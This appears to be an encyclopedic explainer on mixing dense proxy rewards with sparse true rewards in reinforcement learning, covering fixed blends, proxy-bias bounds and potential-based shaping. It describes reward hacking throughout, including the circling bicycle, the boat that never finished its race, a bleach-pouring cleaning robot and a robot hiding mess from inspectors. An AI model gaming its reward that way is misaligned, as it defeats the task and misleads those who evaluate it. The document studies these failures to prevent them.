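# Combining dense proxy rewards with sparse true rewards in reinforcement learning

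## Dense proxy rewards and sparse true rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way. They don't have to supply the right answers in advance, only a reward. For many tasks, though, the only reward that measures success properly is hard to obtain, while an approximate score is often easy to find. Designers who use both have to decide how to combine them, and that decision affects whether the approximate score's errors carry over to the trained agent.

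### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In a board game, the state is the position and the action is a move. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) applies these terms to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). An episode is one full run, such as a game, a robot's attempt to grasp an object, or a complete response.

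Training aims at the discounted return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Language-model training nearly always uses γ = 1, and the return stays finite because responses end. The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over many episodes, and the best policy is the one with the highest J.

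The value function V(s) is the return that the policy earns on average from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage: how much better the action does than the policy's average in that situation. Some algorithms learn Q and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, by moving its parameters along

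∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The algorithm raises the probability of each action the agent tried if its advantage was positive and lowers it if the advantage was negative, with bigger changes for advantages larger in magnitude. It estimates the advantages from the rewards it has observed, so a batch of episodes that all scored zero contains no information about which actions to favour.

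### True reward and proxy reward

Someone learning to bake bread wants the loaf to taste good, but finds out only once per loaf, hours after making the choices that determined the taste. The baker can easily check the height of the dough every ten minutes, and up to a point, taller dough makes better bread. Past that point, the dough over-ferments and the loaf collapses in the oven. A baker who practised on height alone would learn to make the dough taller even when that made the bread worse.

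Taste here is the true reward r, which defines success at the task and has expected discounted return J. Height is a proxy reward h, with expected discounted return H. It is denser and easier to obtain than the true reward, but only roughly aligned with it. Other names for a proxy reward include heuristic, shaping, auxiliary and intrinsic reward, depending on where it comes from.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

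Researchers use the word "sparse" for two different problems, and a proxy does a different job in each.

Sometimes the true reward is *rarely nonzero*. The agent sees it at every step, but it is almost always zero. Most games are like this. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that only the final position has a score of −1, 0 or +1. In other tasks the true reward is *rarely observed*. Every episode has a true score, but the agent sees it for only a few episodes because an expert has to give it. The baker's problem is like this if a professional tastes one loaf in twenty.

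A reward that is rarely nonzero slows learning partly because it makes exploration hard: the agent has to succeed by chance before training can reinforce success. If a task takes 20 correct yes-or-no choices in a row, a random policy succeeds about once in a million episodes, and until then the reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. Sparse rewards also make credit assignment hard, because the agent must work out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward. After a won game of 60 moves, the simplest policy-gradient method raises the probability of all 60, including the blunders, and it has to average over many games to identify the good moves. *MIRA* (2026) lists slow convergence, poor sample efficiency and high variance as the usual symptoms.

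*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve on paper. The agent picks a sequence of velocities, then receives a reward that is large only if it stopped close to a target. Training time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the agent's initial error relative to the target's effective size, but did not grow with the number of time steps. Delaying the reward only added a short later phase in which the agent, already reaching the target, straightened its path.

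So in this model, learning is slow mainly because rewarded actions are rare, and delaying the reward does fairly little harm. Two assumptions limit how widely this result applies. Vastola and Rajan scale the starting policy so that a longer episode is no less likely to end near the target, whereas in the 20-choice task the length is what makes success rare. Their equations also follow the average update and leave out sampling noise, which causes much of the harm from long delays in practice. A dense proxy can still help with both rarity and delay, since it scores individual steps and does so before the first success.

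A rarely observed reward raises a different problem, which is that labels are hard to obtain. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the common reasons for missing scores: people have limited time, sensors fail, and the instruments that measured reward during training may be absent after deployment. They point out that the task doesn't change when a human supervisor leaves the room, since the supervisor would still give the same scores if present.

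Dense rewards do not necessarily remove the need to observe the true reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which gives a negative reward. An optimistic agent, which assumes the best about anything it has not tested, always goes to the near coin because it never observes anything that corrects this assumption. If the zero rewards in the empty cells are replaced with penalties proportional to the distance from the large coin, a very informative dense signal, the agent still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner. It needs to observe the true reward at least once, despite the negative reward for pressing the button.

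### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Work on rarely observed rewards in the safety literature goes back to 2016, when Paul Christiano described semi-supervised reinforcement learning in an informal essay. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-authored, presents it as one way to train a system whose real objective is impractical to evaluate often. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes but is still judged on its performance across all of them. The agent either chooses which episodes are scored (the active version) or has them selected at random (the random version).

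The obvious baseline is to discard the unscored episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this learns very slowly. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that learn almost as fast as if every episode had a score. They suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions on the unscored episodes, discounted to reflect their uncertainty. They also suggested using unscored episodes to learn how the environment behaves, which requires no reward.

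Proxies were central to the proposal. An office-cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and predicts it nearly as well. It would also have to learn when those proxies stop being valid. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the room may look clean to a casual observer, but the proxies no longer predict the inspection result. A robot that is still inspected occasionally therefore has a reason not to hide the mess. This argument assumes that the inspections are thorough enough to find it.

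A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same setting to a language model, training it on mathematics questions of which only some had reference answers. When a question had a reference answer, the reward was 1 if the model's final answer matched it. Otherwise, the model produced several responses, and each one that agreed with the majority received a reward of 1.

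The majority vote fails as a proxy when most of the responses are wrong. Training then rewards the wrong answer, which makes the next vote more lopsided and the model more confident in its error. Without filtering, adding 3,000 unlabelled questions, scored by a related confidence measure, to 1,000 labelled ones raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues did better by filtering the unlabelled questions. They tracked how the model's success rate on each labelled question changed over training, and kept an unlabelled question only if its rate of agreement with the majority followed a similar curve. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions, the model averaged 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used 45,000 questions and no labels. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, it beat a model trained on all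 45,000 with labels. The few true scores helped mostly by showing which proxy scores to trust. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies how to choose which questions to send to annotators under a fixed budget, for the same kind of model.

### How the two rewards combine

Most of these arrangements fit one formula. At update k of the policy, the agent trains on

w_r(k)·r + w_h(k)·h,

where w_r and w_h are the weights on the true and the proxy reward. A fixed blend keeps w_r at 1 and w_h at a constant λ. Annealing brings w_h down during training, usually to zero. In the mathematics example the weights switch with the question, all on r where a reference answer exists and all on h where it does not.

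The written weights can be misleading because a reward's influence depends on its effective weight, the share of the policy update it controls. Suppose the proxy reward h is 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps and the true reward r is 1 at the end. With equal weights and no discounting, the proxy adds 100 to the episode's return and the true reward adds 1.

The reward sum is only one of the places a proxy can enter:

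- In the reward sum, the agent optimizes w_h(k)·h directly along with the true reward.
- In a difference of potentials, the proxy rates how promising each state is, and the agent receives a bonus for the change in that rating, in a form that under standard conditions leaves the best policies as they were.
- With a constraint, the agent may pursue the proxy only while its true return stays at or above some reference level.
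- In the choice of experience, the proxy steers which situations the agent visits, while the final policy learns from the true reward alone.

### Proxy bias and reward hacking

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the tension between training an agent on the sum of the proxy and true rewards and judging it on the true reward. Proxy bias is the loss of true return caused by optimizing the proxy. If training runs to completion, this bias is the difference in true return J between the policy that is best under the true reward r and the policy that is best under the final training signal.

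Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the task. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. An earlier simulated bicycle rode in circles for much the same reason. Amodei and colleagues connect such failures to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can raise its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

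Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that even careful design can rarely produce a proxy that is safe to optimize without limit. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, while the true scores are 1 and 2. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it favours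 cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) over cleaning the kitchen.

These examples allow only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Once the agent may also randomize its actions freely, almost no safe cases remain. The expected return is a sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, weighted by the rewards. Randomizing lets a policy shift those frequencies by small amounts in many directions. Unless two rewards rank every policy identically, or one of them gives every policy the same return, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimize. They add that their definition is conservative, because a proxy fails it if any harmful policy change exists, even one that training may never find.

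Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers worry about. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, and count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized the proxies in four realistic settings, including traffic, the correlation broke down and true reward fell below the base policy's. By this definition, an agent can have proxy bias without reward hacking, because it may earn more true reward than the base policy but still much less than the best policy.

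The main question for any way of combining the two rewards is whether the proxy still affects which policy is best when training ends. If it does, more training will not remove the bias, and a stronger optimizer may make it worse. Otherwise, the proxy can still steer the agent into habits that it never unlearns, but the true reward at least gives the agent an incentive to unlearn them.

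## A bicycle that rode in circles: what a fixed blend does to the best policy

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is the fixed blend, r + λh. The proxy has the same weight throughout training, so if it favours the wrong behaviour, the agent never has an incentive to stop. The standard example is a bicycle simulation from 1998.

### The experiment

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave an agent two problems at once: keep a bicycle upright, and ride it to a particular place. They trained it with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) from the agent's own rides. (That λ sets how far back the credit for a reward spreads, and is unrelated to the blend weight.)

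A penalty for falling was enough on its own to teach an agent to balance a bicycle in the task Randløv describes in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the bicycle's tilt with its rate of change and acceleration. It then chooses one of nine actions, each combining a torque on the handlebars with a sideways shift of weight. The reward is −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The task is to stay up for 1,000 seconds, during which the bicycle travels 2.8 km. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could do this, according to Randløv's popular article in Danish, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998).

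Beginners fall often, so the penalty for falling is informative from the start. Their early rides are too short to learn from a reward for reaching a distant goal. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a proxy that rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On a circle of radius 30 metres, the bicycle gets closer to a distant goal for about half of each lap and further away for the other half. At the speed of the balancing task, the agent would complete about 15 laps in 1,000 seconds and be rewarded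 for about 900 metres of movement towards the goal, with almost no net progress.

There is a practical reason not to penalize riding away from the goal. A beginner has little control over its heading, and such a penalty makes staying upright less valuable. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of c per step adds up to a discounted total of 100c over an endless ride. If c is above 0.01, an agent that is heading away from the goal and cannot yet turn gets a higher return by falling over at once, which carries a penalty of 1.

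An agent might circle because circling maximizes the blended reward, or because it has never reached the goal and has found nothing better. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small maze in which an agent can get stuck without finding the goal. The true reward was at the top, while markers that changed place every episode kept supplying a novelty bonus along the bottom corridor. The agent trained on both rewards earned less true reward than one trained without the bonus. More training or better exploration may help an agent that has not found the goal, but neither helps if circling is optimal. Simple arithmetic shows that circling can be optimal.

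### When circling earns more than arriving

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal is five steps away. Arriving gives a true reward of 1 on the fifth step and ends the ride. The proxy gives 1 for each step closer and 0 for each step away.

Riding straight to the goal earns a true return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and a proxy return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.095. Its blended return is 0.656 + 4.095λ.

Now suppose the agent repeats a loop of two steps closer and two steps away. It never earns true reward. Each lap earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in proxy reward, and each lap counts for 0.9⁴ times as much as the one before, so the blended return is

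λ · 1.9 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 5.525λ.

The loop wins when 5.525λ exceeds 0.656 + 4.095λ, that is, when λ is above 0.656/1.430, or about 0.459. It can win because arriving ends the ride, so the rider stops collecting proxy reward.

The agent can earn more than it does from this loop by riding to one step short of the goal, then alternating forever between one step away and one step closer. That earns 6.547λ, which beats the straight ride once λ is above 0.268. A designer who had checked only the loop might therefore wrongly think λ = 0.3 was safe.

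| Policy | True return J | Proxy return H | Blend at λ = 0.1 | Blend at λ = 0.3 | Blend at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 0.656 | 4.095 | 1.066 | 1.885 | 2.704 |
| Two steps closer, two away | 0 | 5.525 | 0.552 | 1.657 | 2.762 |
| Shuttle one step short | 0 | 6.547 | 0.655 | 1.964 | 3.273 |

Discounting limits how much a loop can earn. In Klassen's example, which has no discounting, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = +1 in total, and the agent can still reach the goal afterwards. It therefore always gains by making one more round trip before it finishes, even if the goal's reward is raised from 100 to a million. Cutting the bonus below 2 would remove this incentive, because every round trip would then lose reward.

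### How much true return a blend can cost

Let π* be a policy that maximizes J, and let π be one that maximizes J + λH. Because π is at least as good as π* under the blend,

J(π) + λH(π) ≥ J(π*) + λH(π*),

and rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ λ[H(π) − H(π*)].

The left side is the proxy bias. The agent gives up at most λ units of true return for each extra unit of proxy return. In the example at λ = 0.5, the shuttle earns 2.452 more proxy return than the straight ride, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1.226 in true return. The actual loss is 0.656. If training stops with the blended return ε short of its maximum, the right side increases by ε.

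The difference H(π) − H(π*) is at most H_max − H_min, the range of H over all policies. A designer who can tolerate a true loss of δ can therefore use any λ up to δ/(H_max − H_min), without knowing the best policy. The range is easy to bound. If h is always between 0 and 1, then H is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 0.05 could then use λ = 0.0005.

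To guarantee no loss at all, the designer also needs the gap Δ, the difference in true return between the best policy and the second-best. Suppose

λ < Δ / (H_max − H_min).

The bound then implies that the loss is less than Δ. Every suboptimal policy loses at least Δ, so the loss must be zero.

This argument counts only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Randomized policies can come arbitrarily close to the best J without reaching it, so including them would make Δ zero. We can leave them out if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, because every fixed reward then has a deterministic optimal policy.

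On the five-step road, if the state is just the position, a policy of this kind either reaches the goal on the fifth step or never does, so Δ is 0.656. H ranges from 0 for riding away forever to 6.547 for the shuttle. These values give a safe weight of 0.100. The best policy doesn't change until the weight reaches 0.268, so the formula is conservative here.

In a real task the designer rarely knows Δ, since finding the best and second-best true returns usually requires solving the task first. The safe weight may also be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 500 steps away, arriving is worth 0.0066 at the start, so Δ is at most 0.0066. If the proxy's range is 100, the safe weight is at most 0.000066.

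A weight that small may not speed up learning much. Suppose that falls make the return vary by about 0.5 from ride to ride, and that two policies differ by 10 in proxy return. At λ = 0.01, the blend separates them by 0.1, and the agent needs roughly (0.5/0.1)² = 25 rides to tell which is better. At λ = 0.000066, it needs more than half a million.

So designers usually tune the weight λ by training at several values and keeping the one with the highest true return. Each value requires a full training run, and the best one may not carry over to the next task. Chen and colleagues found no single weight that worked across the Atari games they tried.

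### Policies as points

The effect of λ is easier to see if we plot each policy as a point, with its true return J on the horizontal axis and its proxy return H on the vertical axis. The straight ride is at (0.656, 4.095), the loop at (0, 5.525) and the shuttle at (0, 6.547).

Policies with equal blended return lie on a straight line of slope −1/λ. The best policy for a given λ is the last point this line touches as it slides up and to the right. At λ = 0 the line is vertical, so the last point is the one furthest right, which has the highest true return. As λ grows the line flattens, until the last point is the highest one, which has the highest proxy return.

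The line through the straight ride and the shuttle has slope −3.737, which corresponds to λ = 0.268. The last point the sliding line touches is the straight ride when λ is below 0.268 and the shuttle when λ is above it. The loop is directly below the shuttle, so it is not the best policy at any weight.

No value of λ makes a compromise, such as shuttling a few times and then finishing, better than both the straight ride and the shuttle. One extra round trip gives the point (0.531, 4.561) and two give (0.430, 4.938), and all such points lie exactly on the line between the straight ride and the shuttle. As λ passes 0.268, the true return of the best policy therefore drops from 0.656 to 0 in a single jump. Raising λ from 0.26 to 0.27 hardly changes the reward, but the best policy no longer finishes the task.

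Larger tasks usually have more corners along the upper-right edge of the cloud of points, and the best policy moves from corner to corner as λ rises. It only ever moves one way. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂, with best policies that have proxy returns H₁ and H₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weight, and adding those two inequalities gives

(λ₂ − λ₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0.

H₂ is therefore at least H₁, so the true return at λ₂ is no higher than at λ₁. If a larger weight produces more true return in an experiment, the agent must have learned faster or explored better, because the larger weight cannot have improved the best policy.

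The boat that circled instead of finishing its race is the extreme case, trained with no weight on the true reward. According to OpenAI, the game gave points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. To make finishing the better policy, a reward for it would have had to outweigh all the points the boat could collect by circling.

### When a fixed blend does no harm

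Even if λ is not small, a fixed blend is harmless when some policy has both the highest true return and the highest proxy return. H(π) − H(π*) is then never positive, so the bound gives a loss of zero at every λ. In the picture, that policy is the point both furthest right and highest, so the sliding line touches it last at any tilt. Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy is much stricter because it covers every pair of policies, whereas this condition lets the two rewards rank worse policies differently as long as they share a best one.

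A penalty for retreat is enough to do this on the five-step road. If each step away from the goal gives −1 instead of 0, the shuttle's proxy return falls to 3.094 and the loop's to 1.050. The straight ride still earns 4.095, now the highest of any policy, so no weight can make the agent prefer not to reach the goal.

The loop's 1.050 is still a flaw. The agent ends each lap where it began but still makes a net gain, because the penalties arrive after the bonuses and γ discounts them more. In a task where the goal is further away or harder to reach, a gain like this could again make looping better than reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that do not come from a potential, and gave a form of bonus that removes the gain exactly. This bonus changes the return of every policy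 from a given starting state by the same amount. All the points in the picture then sit at the same height, the range of H is zero, and the best policy is the same at every λ.

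## Turning advice into a potential: shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward. It collects the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and hands back the potential of the state it leaves. Whatever it collects on one step, it hands back on the next.

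### The theorem

Over the first T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except the two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. The bonuses then total −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on anything it did. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best and the ranking of the others doesn't change either. The same argument, started from any state s and action a, gives

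Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

A weight λ on the bonus only turns Φ into λΦ, which is another potential, so in theory no weight is too large.

On the five-step road with γ = 0.9, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The straight ride earns bonuses of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which sum to 5 after discounting. The loop of two steps closer and two away earns 1.4, 1.3, −0.6 and −0.5. Each lap still has a positive discounted sum of 1.7195, but repeating it forever gives 1.7195/(1 − 0.9⁴), which is also 5. Shuttling back and forth one step short of the goal gives 5 as well. The only difference comes from the true reward, which raises the straight ride's shaped return to 5.656, while the policies that never arrive stay at 5.

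Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding a difference of potentials or multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal model of an environment and its rewards). People sometimes shorten this to "only potentials are safe", which overstates the result. A bonus of any other form will mislead the agent in some environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. For example, the proxy with a penalty for retreat was harmless on the five-step road even though it was not a difference of potentials.

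For a single known environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are safe. A new reward R₂ keeps the same best policies if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are best under the true reward. Ψ is then the value function of the best policy under R₂. This allows many more bonuses than potentials do, but to check the condition a designer has to know the best actions already.

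### Where the episode ends

If an episode ends after T steps, discounting does not shrink the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero, and the term depends on where the agent finished. The standard fix is to give every terminal state a potential of zero, which Bahrpeyma traces to Grześ (2017). The road example satisfied this rule because the goal is at distance zero from itself.

Suppose the designer instead measures the distance to a landmark ten steps beyond the goal, which lowers every potential by 10. A rider who never arrives now collects 15 in bonuses. The straight ride collects 15 − 0.9⁵ · 10 = 9.095 in bonuses plus 0.656 in true reward, for a total of 9.751, so the best policy is now never to arrive. Setting the goal's potential to 0 and leaving the others alone fixes this. The last step then carries a bonus of 11, and every policy's bonuses total 15.

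### How the same total can speed up learning

If shaping adds the same total to every policy's return, it can help only by changing when the agent receives reward. On the road, the first step towards the goal earns 1.4 and the first step away earns −0.4. Without shaping, the agent has to reach the goal before any reward distinguishes the two steps. The ideal potential is V*, the value function of the best policy. With it, each action's expected shaped reward equals its advantage, which is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead.

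Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a potential does the same job as a good first guess. Take two agents that learn a table of Q-values from identical experience. One starts at Q₀ and receives the bonus. The other starts at Q₀ + Φ and receives only the true reward. When the unshaped agent updates an entry, its error term is

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

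and the extra Φ in its table adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to that error. This is exactly the bonus that the shaped agent receives, so both tables change by the same amount at every update. They always differ by Φ(s), which is equal for all actions in a state. Any rule that looks only at differences between actions therefore behaves identically for both agents, including always taking the highest-valued action and doing so with occasional random moves.

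For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends skipping the bonus and using the potential to initialize the values instead. The equivalence also means that a poor potential harms learning as much as poor initial values would. If the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal, whereas if they are too high, polynomial time is enough in a deterministic environment.

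Even the optimal value function, V*, can fail as a potential if the initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at −1 or all started at 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to stabilize, because untried actions tied with the best ones. Starting them at 0.01 solved that problem.

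The reason is in the first update. If every value starts at Q₀, the update moves an action's value towards reward + γQ₀, so the value rises only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. Ideally, only steps to a higher potential would raise the value. With Φ as minus distance and Q₀ = 0, a step away from the goal at distance d earns 0.1d − 0.9, which is positive beyond distance 9. At distance 20, an agent that steps away from the goal earns 1.1 and becomes more likely to do it again. It corrects this only after trying the other direction, which earns 2.9.

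Rescaling the potential doesn't fix the mismatch. If reaching the goal gives 1, everything else gives 0 and Q₀ = 0, the potentials have to stay between 0 and 1. With a potential above 1, entering the goal lowers the action's value on the first visit, and with a potential below 0, ending the episode anywhere raises it. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential adds b to every reward except those for entering a terminal state. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the ordinary reward per step removes the mismatch.

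In a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The shift worked less well when every step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, it lowers non-terminal potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the shaped reward for any ending. Running out of time also counted as an ending, so some agents kept returning to the place where time had once run out, and runs either converged very quickly or not at all. They also used a neural network on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step also gives a reward of −1. Agents solved this task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and the predicted value, 1, gave the best policies.

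### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each bonus uses the potential in force on arrival and the potential in force on departure:

Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Each step's departure term subtracts exactly what the previous step's arrival term added, so the sum still cancels down to −Φ₀(s₀). This can fail for agents that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. As Bahrpeyma explains, the terms no longer cancel if the training code recalculates the arrival term with a newer potential but leaves the departure term unchanged. Recalculating both with the latest potential gives a valid bonus, but each recalculation slightly changes the agent's learning problem.

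### Converting any proxy into a potential

Much advice is about actions rather than states, such as "turn right here" or "push the cart the way the pole leans." The potential can depend on the action as well, which makes the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. When the bonuses are summed over time with discounting, −Φ(s, a) remains after the other terms cancel. This term differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before comparing them.

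Writing advice directly as such a potential doesn't work well. Suppose an expert favours action a in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the agent takes a in one and then a in the other, the bonus without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, and the advice has vanished. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way around this for any proxy h. They looked for a potential that satisfies

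Φ(s, a) = −h(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

Rearranging this gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = h(s, a), so the bonus equals the proxy on average. The same equation defines a value function with −h as the reward. An agent can therefore learn Φ with a standard algorithm while it learns the task, using its latest estimate as a potential that changes over time. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the bonuses cancel to leave −Φ₀(s, a), so nothing needs to be added back if Φ starts at zero everywhere.

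This cannot deliver every proxy at full strength without proxy bias, because once Φ has converged, the bonus is h on average at every step. The agent is then training on r + h, a fixed blend with λ = 1, and it will learn to ride in circles if that is the best policy for the blend.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the error. The sum cancels down to −Φ₀ only when it starts at the first step of training. But the agent compares actions throughout training, and at time t the leftover is −Φₜ(s, a). By then the agent has learned Φₜ from the advice, and −Φₜ estimates the proxy return that follows each action. Potentials that depend only on the state avoid this problem because their leftover is the same for every action.

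The original experiments did not expose the flaw. In a 20-by-20 grid, the proxy reward was 1 for every move right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. An agent that received the proxy directly got worse with training, because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning proxy reward. An agent that received the converted proxy learned faster than one with no proxy. The runs lasted only 100 episodes and the main learning rate shrank throughout, so the agent had probably settled on a policy before Φ converged.

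In the second task, a cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The proxy rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The table gives the average number of steps at the end of training.

| Training signal | γ tuned for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward only | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Proxy added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
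| Converted proxy | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The advice here was good. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that a cycle can even help in this task, because the aim is to keep going as long as possible. Testing for proxy bias requires advice that conflicts with the task.

Behboudian and colleagues ran an experiment in a two-by-two grid where the proxy gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. The agent with the converted proxy never learned the best policy, even when they raised its initial rate of random moves from 10% to 50%. When they added the potential Φₜ back before comparing actions, the agent learned the best policy. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. As the advice accumulates, Φₜ becomes more negative for the recommended actions. The correction uses the latest, most negative value, while the Q-values still reflect less negative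 values from earlier bonuses, so the corrected agent avoids the recommended actions for a while.

### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the true reward only, and learns Φ from −h separately, as before. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest value of

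Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since −Φ is the estimated proxy return, the agent at first follows a mixture of the task and the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent acts on Q alone, and the advice affects it only through the experience already gathered. If enough training remains for Q to converge, the proxy has no effect on the final policy.

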